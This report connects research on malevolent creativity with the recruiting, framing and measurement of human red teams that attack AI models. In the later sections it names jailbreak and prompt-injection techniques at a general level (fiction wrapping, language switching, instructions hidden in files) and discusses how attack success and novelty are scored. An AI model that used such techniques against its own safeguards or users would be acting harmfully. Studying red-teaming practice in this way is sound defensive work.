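# What the psychology of malevolent creativity implies for recruiting and structuring human red teams

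## Malevolent creativity, AI red teaming and what counts as a novel attack

Malevolent creativity is the production of original ideas meant to harm someone. Psychologists first used the term for the inventiveness of terrorists and criminals. They have since studied it largely in university students, asking who has such ideas and what prompts them. Red teaming developed separately, in the military and in computer security. Red teamers have permission to attack a system and try to make it fail, so that its owner can fix the weakness before a real enemy finds it. Companies that build AI models now recruit people for this work, and they especially want attacks that nobody on their own staff has thought of.

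So both fields are concerned with where original harmful ideas come from, and the psychology might help a company assembling a red team decide whom to recruit, how to frame the job (for instance, as routine testing or as playing a criminal), and what to pay for. The help is indirect at best, because nobody appears to have given a malevolent creativity test to people who attack AI systems. Any lesson for red teams is therefore an inference from other settings, and how far to trust it depends on what the tests measure and what a red team is supposed to produce.

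### Harm on purpose and harm by carelessness

*Malevolent Creativity* (Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley, 2008) introduced the concept and argues that it follows the same principles as benevolent creativity, differing only in purpose. If this is right, much of what psychologists know about ordinary creativity should hold for people who think up attacks. The paper also stresses competing solutions, in which attacker and defender each try to outdo the other. *A New Tool to Measure Malevolent Creativity* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2016) makes a related point about pranks, which stop working once people catch on, so the prankster has to keep inventing new ones. Attacks on AI models similarly stop working once the developer patches them, which is why a new kind of attack is worth more than another copy of an old one.

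Psychologists distinguish malevolent creativity, which is meant to cause harm, from negative creativity, which causes harm unintentionally. Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020), in *Motivational Factors in the Typical Display of Humor and Creative Potential*, illustrate the difference with two office employees. An employee who finds ingenious ways to dodge work shows negative creativity, because everyone else is left with more to do. It becomes malevolent creativity when an employee ingeniously sabotages a colleague's work to block that colleague's promotion. In AI, an example of negative creativity might be someone who finds a clever way to switch off a chatbot's warnings because they are annoying, then posts it where people who intend harm can read it.

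The meaning of "negative creativity" has shifted over time. *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* (Tadik, Bahar and Runco, 2025) quotes an earlier definition that included intent to harm, so an older study of negative creativity may be about deliberate harm.

### Four ways of measuring it

*Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) reports that the Scopus database listed 182 papers on "dark creativity", the umbrella term for both kinds, by July 2025. Almost all of this research is about having harmful ideas, which researchers measure in four ways.

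One method is based on the alternate uses task, a standard test of divergent thinking, which means generating many different answers to an open question. People list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and raters identify the uses that would hurt somebody. Some researchers consider it an advantage that participants aren't prompted to think of harm. But harmful answers are rare, and Hao and colleagues point out that hitting a person with a brick is malevolent but not novel. Someone who lists many uses may also include a violent one simply because the list is long.

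Other researchers pose an open social problem and again leave harm out of the request. Tadik and colleagues gave 217 students six such problems, with three minutes for each. Three involved unfair treatment, such as a hostile manager misrepresenting you to superiors, and three were everyday situations, such as having to let a friend know that the meal they cooked you was bad. The instructions asked only for as many answers as possible, and left out the word "creative" in case it nudged people towards harm. Two raters then looked for answers that were both harmful and original. They found an average of only 1.6 per student across the three unfair scenarios combined, and 0.8 across the three everyday ones. Counts this low make it hard to rank people against each other.

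The quickest method is a questionnaire, the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, which Hao and colleagues developed with 908 respondents in China. It has 13 items about hurting people, lying and playing tricks. Respondents rate how often each applies to them, from 0 for never to 4 for usually, and the ratings add up to a single score. Some items are about thoughts and others about deeds, and one concerns ideas of hurting oneself. Only two explicitly mention newness or originality, so a person who often tells unimaginative lies could score quite high. The last item, on how often one looks for ideas at the margins of the rules when the conventional approach has failed, is probably the closest to a red teamer's work.

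In malevolent creativity tests, participants read about a provocation and come up with original ways to take revenge. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold‐Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) describes a version built at the University of Graz, which has four scenarios. In the best known, a neighbour promises to pay you for helping to renovate a flat and afterwards insists you imagined the agreement. Participants picture this happening to them, then have three minutes to write down as many original ways of getting back at the neighbour as they can, preferably ones nobody could trace to them. The instructions state that the situation is hypothetical and that participants may write down things they would never do.

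Four raters score every idea for malevolence and for originality, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Three figures matter later:

- Fluency is the number of non-identical ideas that are at least slightly malevolent.
- Originality is the average of the raters' originality scores.
- The total malevolent creativity score is the number of malevolent ideas with an average originality of 2 or more, which the scale labels "moderately original".

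Suppose someone writes six ideas for the neighbour scenario. Four are malevolent, and three of those are also moderately original, so fluency is 4 and the total score is 3. Across all four scenarios, the Graz participants averaged about 18 ideas, and 91% of the ideas were at least slightly malevolent, so the explicit request does solve the problem of malevolent answers being rare.

The revenge test's total score is a count, so people who write more will tend to clear the originality threshold more often. *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg, 2026) explains that alternate uses tasks often come with a separate flexibility score, the number of different categories a person's answers fall into. The revenge test has no such score, so it doesn't reward range. Six different rumours about the neighbour could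 score as high as six quite different schemes, provided the raters found each rumour moderately original.

The questionnaire and the revenge tests agree only weakly. The 2025 review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues reports correlations between *r* = 0.14 and *r* = 0.36, which means that one measure accounts for 2% to 13% of the variation in the other. In the most recent check, Ceballos and colleagues gave 248 American undergraduates the neighbour scenario without a time limit. Self-reported behaviour correlated with the various test scores at 0.13 to 0.18, near the bottom of the review's range. A recruiter who substituted the questionnaire for the test would therefore select largely different people.

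### From the idea to the act

The low correlation with self-reports probably means both that the questionnaire is poor and that people who are good at inventing revenge seldom take it. The 2025 review lists several reasons why someone might do well on a revenge test without being vengeful. Some participants apply their general creativity to whatever the experimenter asks for. Others have picked up ideas from watching people or from films, and some enjoy playing with a taboo when it has no consequences. In one study in the review, officers in a maximum-security prison produced more malevolent ideas than the inmates did.

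Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues break the route from idea to act into stages. A person first settles what the problem is, then generates ideas, judges them and forecasts how they would turn out, perhaps tries them on other people, selects one, and carries it out, a last stage called malevolent innovation. Most ideas never reach that stage. In one of the Graz samples, only 20 of 107 participants said they would carry out their revenge ideas, and those who said no had scored higher on the revenge test than those who said yes. In a second sample, of 79 people, about 7% said yes. The researchers acknowledge that a yes-or-no question is a crude measure, but finer measures have not shown much more. In three other studies, people rated their wish to act on a five-point scale, and the correlation between these ratings and test performance ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. Total scores on the revenge test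 also had no significant correlation with self-reported misconduct, at school or in the previous month.

For a company hiring red teamers this is mildly reassuring, since a talent for harmful ideas is weak evidence that a person will do harm. It also shows that the tests leave out much of the job, because a red teamer has to make an attack work, while participants in a revenge study never find out whether their plans would have worked. People are generally poor at picking the best of their own creative ideas, but a red teamer may be able to get around this by trying them all. That is easy when an attack is a paragraph of text, and much harder when it takes days to set up.

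### Who attacks AI systems, and when they have succeeded

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed the practice's spread to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found three sorts of attacker: experts whom a company had picked for their knowledge of a field such as medicine or national security, crowds of online workers or visitors to an event, and language models that attack other language models. The psychology of malevolent creativity is relevant to the first two. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 38 human and 190 automated efforts and found targets ranging from plain text models to deployed agents, which are models that take actions through other software. Someone attacking a chat model usually wants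 a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An agent is also open to prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its own user.

An attack succeeds when it produces the forbidden result. In some exercises the attackers judge this themselves afterwards, answering yes or no to whether a reply was bad. In others a judge gives each reply a number. For their own simulations, Feffer and colleagues had a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale and counted a six or higher as a success. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *PersonaTeaming*, a 2026 study of automated attackers that adopt different personas, treats this rate as its main measure of potency. The rate depends on what counts as a success, and the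 2024 survey found no consensus on how to assess these exercises.

### Success, variety and novelty

A red team can achieve a high success rate with a single trick. Feffer and colleagues describe evaluators with little time who kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there, while harder areas may have gone entirely untested. Anyone who sees only the success count from such an exercise will think it went well. One might want three different things from a red team: many successful attacks, successful attacks of many kinds, and successful attacks of a kind nobody knew about.

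In an invented example, the red teamer with more successes finds fewer kinds of attack. Anna and Ben each make 40 attempts on the same model. Anna succeeds 20 times, each time on a different topic but always by wrapping the forbidden request in fiction. Ben succeeds four times: once with fiction, once by switching languages, once with instructions hidden in a file, and once in a way the developer has never seen.

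| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 4 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 10% |
| Kinds of successful attack | 1 | 4 |
| Variety index (0 = all one kind) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Successful attacks of a previously unknown kind | 0 | 1 |

The variety index in the table is the Gini–Simpson index, which *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for automated attacks on agents, applies to confirmed vulnerabilities. It is the chance that two successes drawn at random with replacement belong to different kinds, which equals 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each kind's share of the successes. Anna's successes are all of one kind, so she gets 1 − 1² = 0. Ben's are split evenly among four kinds, so he gets 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75.

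Anna has five times as many successful attacks as Ben. Her twenty examples show the developer how reliably the weakness can be exploited across topics, and they give it something to train against. But she added no kind of attack to the table that the developer would otherwise have missed, while Ben added three, including the only new one.

Variety is also different from novelty. Four attacks of four familiar kinds score 0.75 on the index but show the developer no new kind of attack. Adding Ben's unknown attack to Anna's twenty gives an index of only 0.09 for the 21 successes, although the batch contains the most valuable find of the exercise. Because the index gives most weight to the most common kinds and hardly changes when a rare one is added, it is useful for identifying a team that relies on one easy trick but poor at detecting a discovery.

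How many kinds of attack a red teamer has found also depends on how the kinds are defined. *ASPIRE* sorts vulnerabilities by their consequence, by the method of injection and by where the attacker hid the instructions, and a set of attacks can vary on one of these while staying much the same on another. If attacks are sorted by topic, Anna has found twenty kinds. Software that compares wording would probably rate her attacks as diverse too. *PersonaTeaming* scores diversity by how few words the attacks have in common, and twenty stories on twenty topics need not share many. A more refined technique places texts in a mathematical space according to their meaning and measures the distances between them, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) raises a similar objection, that spreading attacks out in that space does not necessarily yield different attack styles or categories of risk. *Attacker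 Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses such distances for a narrower purpose. It compares a trained AI attacker with its untrained version on the same forbidden behaviour, and looks for cases where, as with Anna, the attacks have become less varied but still succeed.

Measuring novelty requires a record of what people already know, which success rates and variety indices do not need. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports novelty separately from the rate of discovery and the coverage of threat categories, and measures it against starting examples, public benchmarks and known families of attack. Psychologists measure originality differently. The revenge test relies on raters' judgments, while Tadik and colleagues, in scoring general creative potential, counted an answer as original if no more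 than 3% of the sample had given it. An attack could easily meet that threshold among a few hundred crowdworkers and still be familiar to the developer's security staff. High originality scores are therefore some reason to expect novel attacks from a person, but they do not measure whether those attacks are new to the field.

### Revenge on a neighbour, attacks on a machine

The largest mismatch between the two literatures is the task. The tests ask people to imagine revenge on someone who has wronged them. Red teamers have the owner's permission to attack an AI system that has not wronged them, and the system responds to their attacks.

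Red teamers fall outside the strict definition of malevolent creativity because they do not intend to harm anyone. This matters less than it seems, because the students in Graz were not going to harm anyone either. They produced harmful ideas because a researcher had asked for them and had said the exercise was hypothetical. In that respect, a revenge test is more like a red-team assignment than a crime. However, the student is told to look for revenge that nobody can trace, while a red teamer has to describe the attack well enough for a stranger to reproduce it.

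The provocation is harder to explain away. Participants in the Graz study rated how much the scenarios would provoke a person at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and anger and threat tend to raise scores on these tests. It is not obvious what would have the same effect on someone paid to probe a chatbot. Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2022) offer a clue in *Target Personification Influences the Positive Emotional Link*, which proposes that thinking up new ways to do harm can put people in a good mood, which then makes them keener to carry the ideas out. In their third study, with 214 participants, this link depended on how far people saw the target as a person. Some red teamers may well see a chatbot that apologises and argues as a person, though presumably hardly any would see an agent that sorts invoices that way. However, the study was about the wish to act and does not show whether ideas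 against a human-like target are any more original.

Red teaming also involves feedback, which a revenge test lacks because participants only write down ideas and the neighbour never replies. A red teamer reads the model's refusal, guesses the reason for it, changes something and tries again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. Some novel attacks probably start as a sudden malicious idea of the sort the tests could detect. Others must come from repeated variations on something that nearly worked. For those, the useful traits would be patience and a knack for learning from refusals, and none of the four measures covers either one.

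## Experiments that provoke people into harmful ideas

In a situational induction, psychologists provoke people instead of only describing a provocation, as a revenge test does. They cheat participants in a game, make them feel shut out or ask them to relive something infuriating, and then study the ideas they come up with. If provoked people are better at inventing ways to cause harm, a company might get more from its current red teamers by changing their working conditions.

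Provocation could increase the number of ideas, their harmfulness or their originality, and a red team would value these very differently. Extra harmfulness would add almost nothing, because red teamers are already assigned to produce harmful results. Extra ideas help if each one takes little effort to try. Only originality affects whether someone finds a new kind of attack, and many of the experiments combine it with other measures in a single score.

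### Threat and unfair treatment

*Why Social Threat Motivates Malevolent Creativity* (Baas, Roskes and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which students who were made to feel more threatened had more malevolent ideas. The threat came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets the smallest payoff, and the defector gets the largest. Some students stood to lose a substantial sum if the other player defected, and others only a little, according to *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (Dolan, 2019). In the first study, 113 students then listed new uses for a brick, and the malevolent ideas included using it as a weapon. In the second, 79 students listed negotiation tactics, and the malevolent ideas included intimidating the other side.

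It is less clear that their ideas were more original. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, in a review that Baas co-wrote, explain that the brick task's malevolent creativity score included originality, so a higher score doesn't show whether harmfulness or originality increased. The effect in the negotiation study was strongest among people who enjoy thinking hard, which probably describes many red teamers. Baas told Dolan that it is "a big leap" from these tasks to malevolent creativity in the real world.

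Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfairness brings malice*, scored the outcomes separately. They had 105 Chinese college students play 15 rounds of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The students believed they were playing against a real person, but a computer made the offers. It offered 52 students roughly even splits and the other 53 lopsided ones, such as nine coins to one. Everyone then had five minutes to work out how to embarrass a teacher in front of the class, and another five to work out how to embarrass a romantic rival.

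The two groups produced similar numbers of ideas (*p* = 0.071). The cheated students' ideas were more harmful (partial eta squared = 0.42) and more original (0.28). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with the experimental condition. A value of 0.28 is very large and corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations in originality between the groups.

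The true effect may be smaller. The game made the cheated students only mildly angry, raising their anger from 2.3 to 3.9 on a nine-point scale. The same three raters scored harmfulness and originality, and a shocking idea may look original partly because it is shocking. The paper also gives the cheated group the lower average originality score (2.31 against 2.78). The labels were probably swapped, because that group had more ideas that were both malevolent and original (2.15 per person against 1.28).

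Zhang and colleagues also sorted the ideas into physical aggression, social aggression, damage to property, and tricks, and found no difference between the groups. So the cheated students seem to have thought of more original versions of the same kinds of harm. Four categories are too coarse to reveal a new type of trick, but the result still gives red teams a reason not to treat a higher originality rating as a sign of new kinds of attack.

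Other forms of bad treatment have similar effects, though the evidence on originality is thinner. Tadik and colleagues describe an older experiment in which students alphabetised a list of job applicants to earn up to six tickets for a $50 lottery. Half got all six tickets and half got none, and those who got none later had more malevolent creative ideas. The review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues covers two more experiments. In one, social exclusion raised scores on a revenge task even though the targets had nothing to do with the exclusion. In the other, researchers made leaders fear losing power and then gave them an insubordinate employee to deal with. Among leaders with a weak sense of responsibility, the fear led to more anger at the employee, and the anger led to more harmful solutions. This result doesn't show that the solutions were more original.

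Tadik and colleagues compared how the same 217 students answered unfair and everyday problems. The difference in the number of answers that were both harmful and original was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations. However, everyone did the unfair problems first, and students had to say what they would do in those but find ways to say something awkward in the everyday ones. Unfairness also wasn't necessary, since having to tell a friend that dinner was bad drew about as many harmful, original answers (0.42 per student) as a roommate's loud music did (0.46).

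In *The Effect of Infectious Disease Threat on Malevolent Creativity*, researchers primed people to think about either infectious disease or natural disasters, and showed them a face with or without a birthmark, which people can mistake for a sign of illness. Thinking about disease increased the number of malevolent ideas only when people also saw the birthmarked face, and the effect was small (partial eta squared 0.03). A general sense of danger may not be enough to provoke harmful ideas unless people can associate it with a particular person.

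### Anger, sadness and fear

Being cheated is unpleasant in several ways, so some researchers have tried to isolate anger. Cheng, Lu and Hao (2021), in *The effect of anger on malevolent creativity*, compared three groups of 34 people: one they made angry, one they made sad, and a control group. Average anger in the angry group rose from 1.6 to 5.2, and average sadness in the sad group rose from 2.0 to 5.0. Sadness is a useful comparison because both groups felt bad, but the angry people became more aroused and the sad people less so. Anger improved performance on the malevolent task, and the researchers linked this to greater arousal and more aggressive thoughts.

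Their second experiment tested ways of calming down. Three groups of 40 people became about equally angry. One group then practised reappraisal, which means thinking about the event in a less upsetting way, and their anger fell from 4.2 to 2.0, close to where it had started. Anger fell from 4.5 to 2.9 in a group that suppressed its outward signs, and barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.0, in the group that did neither. Anger can outlast the moment that caused it, but people can get rid of most of it quickly. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues cite work linking poor reappraisal of anger to higher malevolent creativity. If that link is causal, a red teamer who is good at staying calm would lose whatever advantage anger brings.

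The same researchers ran a follow-up with 108 students, reported in *The effect of anger on different forms of malevolent creative performance* (2021). For five minutes, 36 students recalled an event that had made them angry, 36 recalled something frightening, and 36 wrote out their schedule for the day. All of them then did three tasks, which called for ideas about hurting someone, lying and playing a trick. Compared with the students who wrote out their schedules, the angry students had more ideas on all three tasks, and more original ones. Their ideas were also more harmful on the hurting and lying tasks, but not on the trick task.

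The result for tricks is the most interesting for red teams. It suggests that anger can make ideas more original without making them nastier, so raters probably weren't scoring ideas as more original just because they were impressed by cruelty. Tricks and lies are also closer than physical harm to what people do when they try to talk a chatbot out of a refusal.

The effect looks much smaller when the evidence is pooled. *Anger might enhance creative performance* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of anger and creative performance by Xing, Zhang, Kan and Hao, which covers 23 articles with 2,413 participants. In 18 articles, researchers made people angry, and in the other five they measured how angry people already were. The overall association was positive but weak, and it varied a lot within and between studies.

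Anger was more strongly associated with malevolent creativity than with creativity in general, as the experiments above would suggest. The association was also stronger when researchers induced the anger, when imagination played a part in producing it, and in more recent studies. It did not depend on which creative outcome a study reported, so there is no sign that anger helps originality more than it helps the number of ideas.

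The association was almost absent in studies from Western countries. Culture or the methods of particular laboratories might explain this. Ning Hao's group in Shanghai ran the anger and ultimatum game experiments described here, and Hao also co-wrote the meta-analysis. I would want a large replication by another group before expecting anger to make a European or American red team more original.

### Why provocation might change people's ideas

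*Creativity under the gun* (2017), an Amsterdam dissertation, notes that threats raised creativity in some earlier studies and lowered it in others, and that no one had convincingly explained the difference. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which have different implications for someone attacking a machine.

One possible explanation is arousal. Feelings that energise people seem to make them more creative, whether the feelings are pleasant or unpleasant. But in the 108-student experiment, arousal helped to explain only the number and originality of ideas for hurting someone, not the gains for lies or tricks. A company therefore may not be able to get the same results by using excitement instead of anger.

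Aggressive thoughts helped explain the gains on all three tasks. Researchers measure these thoughts with a word puzzle in which people choose one of three characters to complete a word, much like turning "s_are" into "share", "stare" or "scare" in English. In the ultimatum game experiment, the cheated students' aggressive choices rose from about 9 to 12.5 out of 25, while the control group's hardly changed. This mechanism makes the gains less likely to transfer to AI red teaming. Someone with aggression on their mind may find it easier to think of ways to humiliate a rival, but it is hard to see why aggression would help them guess how an AI agent handles instructions in a spreadsheet.

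These explanations rest on mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether anger affects ideas by increasing arousal or aggressive thoughts. The researchers manipulated anger but only measured arousal and aggressive thoughts, so something else that rises with them could explain the effect.

A third possibility is persistence. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest that people under threat keep working on the problem for longer, care less about self-control and want to regain power. Persistence would help a red teamer, but there are kinder ways to encourage it, such as giving people enough time.

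The remaining explanation is that conflict focuses people's attention on whatever is relevant to it. De Dreu and Nijstad (2008) proposed this in *Conflict and creativity*, predicting that people in conflict would become more flexible and inventive about the conflict itself and less so about everything else. Their experiments supported this view over an older one, threat rigidity, which holds that conflict makes people narrow-minded and less creative in general.

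This is why Baas and colleagues expected threatened students to be less creative outside the area of the threat. A person worrying about exploitation would put their mental effort into fighting back and have less left for harmless ideas. The prediction held only in the brick study, where threatened students had fewer creative ideas unrelated to the threat. In the negotiation study, they had more malevolent ideas without having fewer unrelated ones.

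The attention account implies that the source of a threat matters a great deal for a red team. If a manager threatens the staff, they would probably put their most inventive thinking into dealing with the manager. The brick study suggests they might even become less creative about attacking the model, because it is unrelated to the threat.

### Moral restraint

Provocation may also work by giving people an excuse. Psychologists call the ways people justify to themselves the harm they do "moral disengagement". Examples include giving the harm a milder name, passing the responsibility to others or deciding that the victim deserved it. In *Moral Disengagement as a Main Component of Malevolent Creative Potential*, Segatta, Pozzoli and Agnoli (2025) used a 32-item questionnaire to measure how prone 190 adults were to moral disengagement. The participants also responded to two revenge scenarios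 and two harmless problems, such as how to get a dictionary down from a high shelf when the ladder is broken.

In the revenge scenarios, more malevolent answers tended to be more original, but only among people with medium or high moral disengagement. For people with average disengagement, each extra point of malevolence on a five-point scale went with 0.67 extra points of originality, also on a five-point scale. The difference was 1.17 points for people one standard deviation above the average, and 0.16 points for people one standard deviation below it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

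Being asked for harmful ideas may not be enough to make scrupulous people more original. Segatta and colleagues asked their participants for revenge ideas, yet malevolence was not linked to originality in the more scrupulous ones. Perhaps those people would do better as red teamers, because the system's owner has asked them to attack it and will use the results to fix it, whereas revenge on a neighbour has no such good purpose. The study didn't test this. It also measured moral disengagement without trying to change it, so it can't show that loosening someone's scruples would make their ideas more original.

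Another problem is that originality in the revenge scenarios averaged 1.21 on a scale that starts at 1, so most answers were not original at all, and a fairly small number of more original ones must account for the pattern. Originality on the harmless problems correlated more strongly with originality in the revenge scenarios (*r* = 0.67) than moral disengagement did (*r* = 0.42).

Tadik and colleagues found no sign that morality changes the relationship between creativity and malevolent creativity. However, they measured morality by asking how often people did good deeds, such as volunteering for a charity. Someone who volunteers often can still be quick to excuse harm, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

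### Competition and permission as milder cues

People may not need to be angry to come up with harmful ideas. In *Creativity for Deliberate Harm*, Gutworth, Cushenbery and Hunter (2018) tested formal and informal situational cues in two laboratory experiments. In a workplace, formal cues would include official goals and rules, and informal ones would include how colleagues talk and behave. Both kinds predicted malevolent creativity even after the researchers controlled for personality and cognitive ability. This is encouraging for a company that wants to change the setting rather than its staff, although evidence later in this report shows that stable traits matter too.

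Of the milder cues, competition has the best evidence on originality. In three experiments, De Dreu and Nijstad found that people with a conflict mindset thought of a greater number of competitive tactics, and more original ones, than people with a cooperative mindset. The effect was strongest in people who don't mind leaving a question open.

Being in a conflict seems to matter more than which side people are on. Van Leeuwen and Baas (2017), in *Creativity Under Attack*, assigned 115 people in Amsterdam to be attackers, defenders or neither. They tested the prediction that attackers would be more creative than defenders, and found no difference. Defenders had more ideas than people with neither role, and attackers and defenders both had more aggressive ideas. Both groups felt more anxious, but the anxiety did not account for the extra ideas.

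Here are the results that can be separated by outcome:

| Experiment | Cue | Number of ideas | Harmfulness | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Lu and Hao's follow-up, hurting and lying | Recalled anger | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Cheng, Lu and Hao's follow-up, tricks | Recalled anger | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unfair offers | No clear change | Higher | Higher |
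| De Dreu and Nijstad | Conflict mindset | Higher | Not the focus | Higher |
| Van Leeuwen and Baas | Attacker or defender role | Higher for defenders | More aggressive ideas | No advantage for attackers over defenders |

None of these experiments compares anger with competition directly, so they don't show which has the larger effect. But if framing the task as a competition can also raise originality, a company has little reason to make anyone angry.

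It does matter whom people compete against. *Competitive mindsets, creativity, and the role of regulatory focus* looked at competition with members of one's own group. A competitive mindset had no direct effect on creativity, but it made people focus on their responsibilities, which reduced creativity. On this evidence, it would be better for red teamers to compete against the people defending the model than against each other.

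The effect of permission is harder to assess, because experimenters usually give it to everyone. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly told both of their groups to concentrate on creative ideas, however immoral or unacceptable. The experiment therefore measured the gain from unfair treatment when people already had explicit permission, but not what permission achieves alone.

A rough comparison between studies suggests that asking people for harmful ideas greatly increases how many they give. Nearly all the ideas on the Graz revenge test were harmful, whereas harmful, original answers were rare when Tadik and colleagues left harm out of the request. The scoring differed, so the results are not strictly comparable. A red-team brief already includes both the request for harmful ideas and permission to give them, and these probably account for most of the increase in harmfulness. Separate experiments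 have tested how the exact wording affects originality.

### Would provocation help a red team?

The best argument that anger would carry over to red teaming is that it spreads easily from one target to another. The students in the ultimatum game thought another player had cheated them, and became more inventive about embarrassing a teacher and a rival who had done nothing to them. Excluded people likewise had more ideas for revenge on people who had not excluded them. Anger also made lies and tricks more original, so it might do the same for jailbreaks that deceive a chatbot.

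However, the targets in all these cases were people. Nguyen and colleagues' finding about human-like targets gives some reason to expect a weaker response to software, though it concerned the wish to act. I think the effect could plausibly carry over to a chatbot that argues back, but is unlikely to carry over to an agent that processes files. To attack that kind of agent, a person needs to understand how it treats its input, and aggressive thoughts would not help with that.

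A red teamer might also get angry at the model itself after it repeatedly refuses the same request. This would fit the attention account better, because the source of the anger would also be the target, and managers would not have to provoke it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this frustration leads to better attacks or just more repetition.

Another obstacle is that red teaming can go on for days, whereas the recall task took five minutes and the students in the ultimatum game had ten minutes for their ideas. Cheng, Lu and Hao cite Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2011), who found that angry people's creative output peaks early, then declines, and is relatively unstructured. Anger might therefore help in a short brainstorming session at the start of a project, but it looks like a poor fit for the slower work of reading refusals and changing one thing at a time. A manager could keep provoking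 people, but none of these experiments tested repeated provocation, which people would presumably learn to expect.

Threat may also affect which ideas people choose to pursue. In *Creative responses to imminent threats*, Cheng, Baas and De Dreu (2018) showed people pictures of armed attacks and had them pick one of two responses. In their first study, 134 participants had seven seconds to choose, and half of them also got ten seconds to think beforehand. In some pairs, the two responses were equally useful but differed in originality, such as lying still on the floor or convincing the attacker that he had the wrong person.

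Across three studies, people chose and thought of useful responses more than original ones, and time pressure did not change this. They were more willing to be original when the attack was aimed at them, because they then saw original responses as more effective. A red teamer who fears missing a target for successful attacks faces a much milder threat, but might well also favor useful responses over original ones and repeat whatever worked last time, ending up like Anna with twenty successes from a single trick.

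Even if provocation worked, using it on staff would raise a serious ethical objection. Zhang and colleagues had approval from a university committee and written consent from students who came for a single session, and their deception did the students little harm. But a company that cheated its red teamers out of a bonus to sharpen their thinking would wrong them. Employees also can't walk away as easily as a student can leave an experiment, particularly if the person provoking them decides whether to renew their contracts.

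Consent doesn't fully solve this. A provocation such as rigged offers works only if people don't know the offers are rigged, so asking for specific consent beforehand would spoil it. Recalling an infuriating event is easier to defend, because a company can explain the exercise in advance and let people decline. But it asks employees to relive upsetting memories in a job that some already find distressing, for a gain that is weak on average and may not exist in Western samples. They could also direct the anger at colleagues, because it readily spreads to people who had no part in causing it.

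Competition raises fewer of these problems. A company can truthfully tell a red team that the developers think their new safeguards will hold, and invite the team to prove them wrong.

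## Studies of which people produce original harmful ideas

A company can also try to get more original attacks by hiring different people. To do that, it needs to know which traits predict originality, not just which predict a large number of ideas or a taste for cruelty. In most of the research, students respond to revenge scenarios. A few studies look at prisoners and prison staff, and one project recorded skilled attackers at work on a computer network but did not score their originality.

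### Creative ability, antagonism and anger

Perchtold‐Stefan and colleagues looked for predictors of scores on the Graz revenge test in 105 people, most of them students. They measured ordinary creative ability with a German test that gives people about two minutes per harmless topic to come up with as many ideas as possible. They used a long questionnaire to measure antagonism, a personality trait that covers manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity. Participants also rated how angry they felt on arrival, before seeing any of the scenarios.

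The total malevolent creativity score correlated with creative ability (0.36), antagonism (0.42) and anger (0.30). The researchers then put all three into one regression, along with gender and four other personality traits, to see what each explained that the others did not. The semipartial correlations were 0.32 for creative ability, 0.26 for antagonism and 0.19 for anger. Squaring these shows that creative ability uniquely explained about 10% of the variation in scores, antagonism about 7% and anger about 4%. The whole model explained 33%.

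So it seems that people can score high by being inventive, even if they are calm and agreeable, or by being antagonistic, even if they aren't especially inventive. The anger result is surprising because the average anger rating was only 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the correlation reflects small differences among mostly calm people. The researchers warn that eight predictors are a lot for 105 participants, and that the coefficients might shift in a larger sample.

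The total score favours people who write a lot, so average originality per idea gives a different picture:

| Predictor | Correlation with total score | Own share of variation in total score | Correlation with average originality | Same, with harmfulness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas on the ordinary creativity test | 0.36 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Antagonism | 0.42 | 7% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
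| Anger on arrival | 0.30 | 4% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

None of the correlations with average originality is statistically significant, and the one for creative ability is the weakest. But the ratings of originality and harmfulness correlated at 0.62, so antagonistic people might look slightly more original only because their ideas are more harmful. The relevant comparison for a red team is how original people are at a given level of harm.

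The last column is a rough estimate of this from the published correlations. If *r*ₓₒ is a trait's correlation with originality, *r*ₓₕ its correlation with harmfulness and *r*ₒₕ the correlation between the two ratings, the partial correlation is

(*r*ₓₒ − *r*ₓₕ*r*ₒₕ) / √((1 − *r*ₓₕ²)(1 − *r*ₒₕ²)).

For antagonism this is (0.18 − 0.20 × 0.62) / √(0.96 × 0.62), or about 0.07. For creative ability it rises to 0.19, because people who did well on the ordinary test had slightly less harmful ideas than average. With 105 participants, even 0.19 falls just short of significance, so it is only a weak reason to favour creative ability over antagonism.

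Other studies disagree about how far originality carries over from harmless problems to harmful ones. In the Graz study, originality on the ordinary test and on the revenge test correlated at only 0.11, compared with 0.67 in the study by Segatta and colleagues. The Graz figure is probably too low, because it relies on one subtest in which participants were asked for many different uses of an object, but not for original ones. Segatta and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using everyday problems for both tests, although few of their participants' revenge ideas were original.

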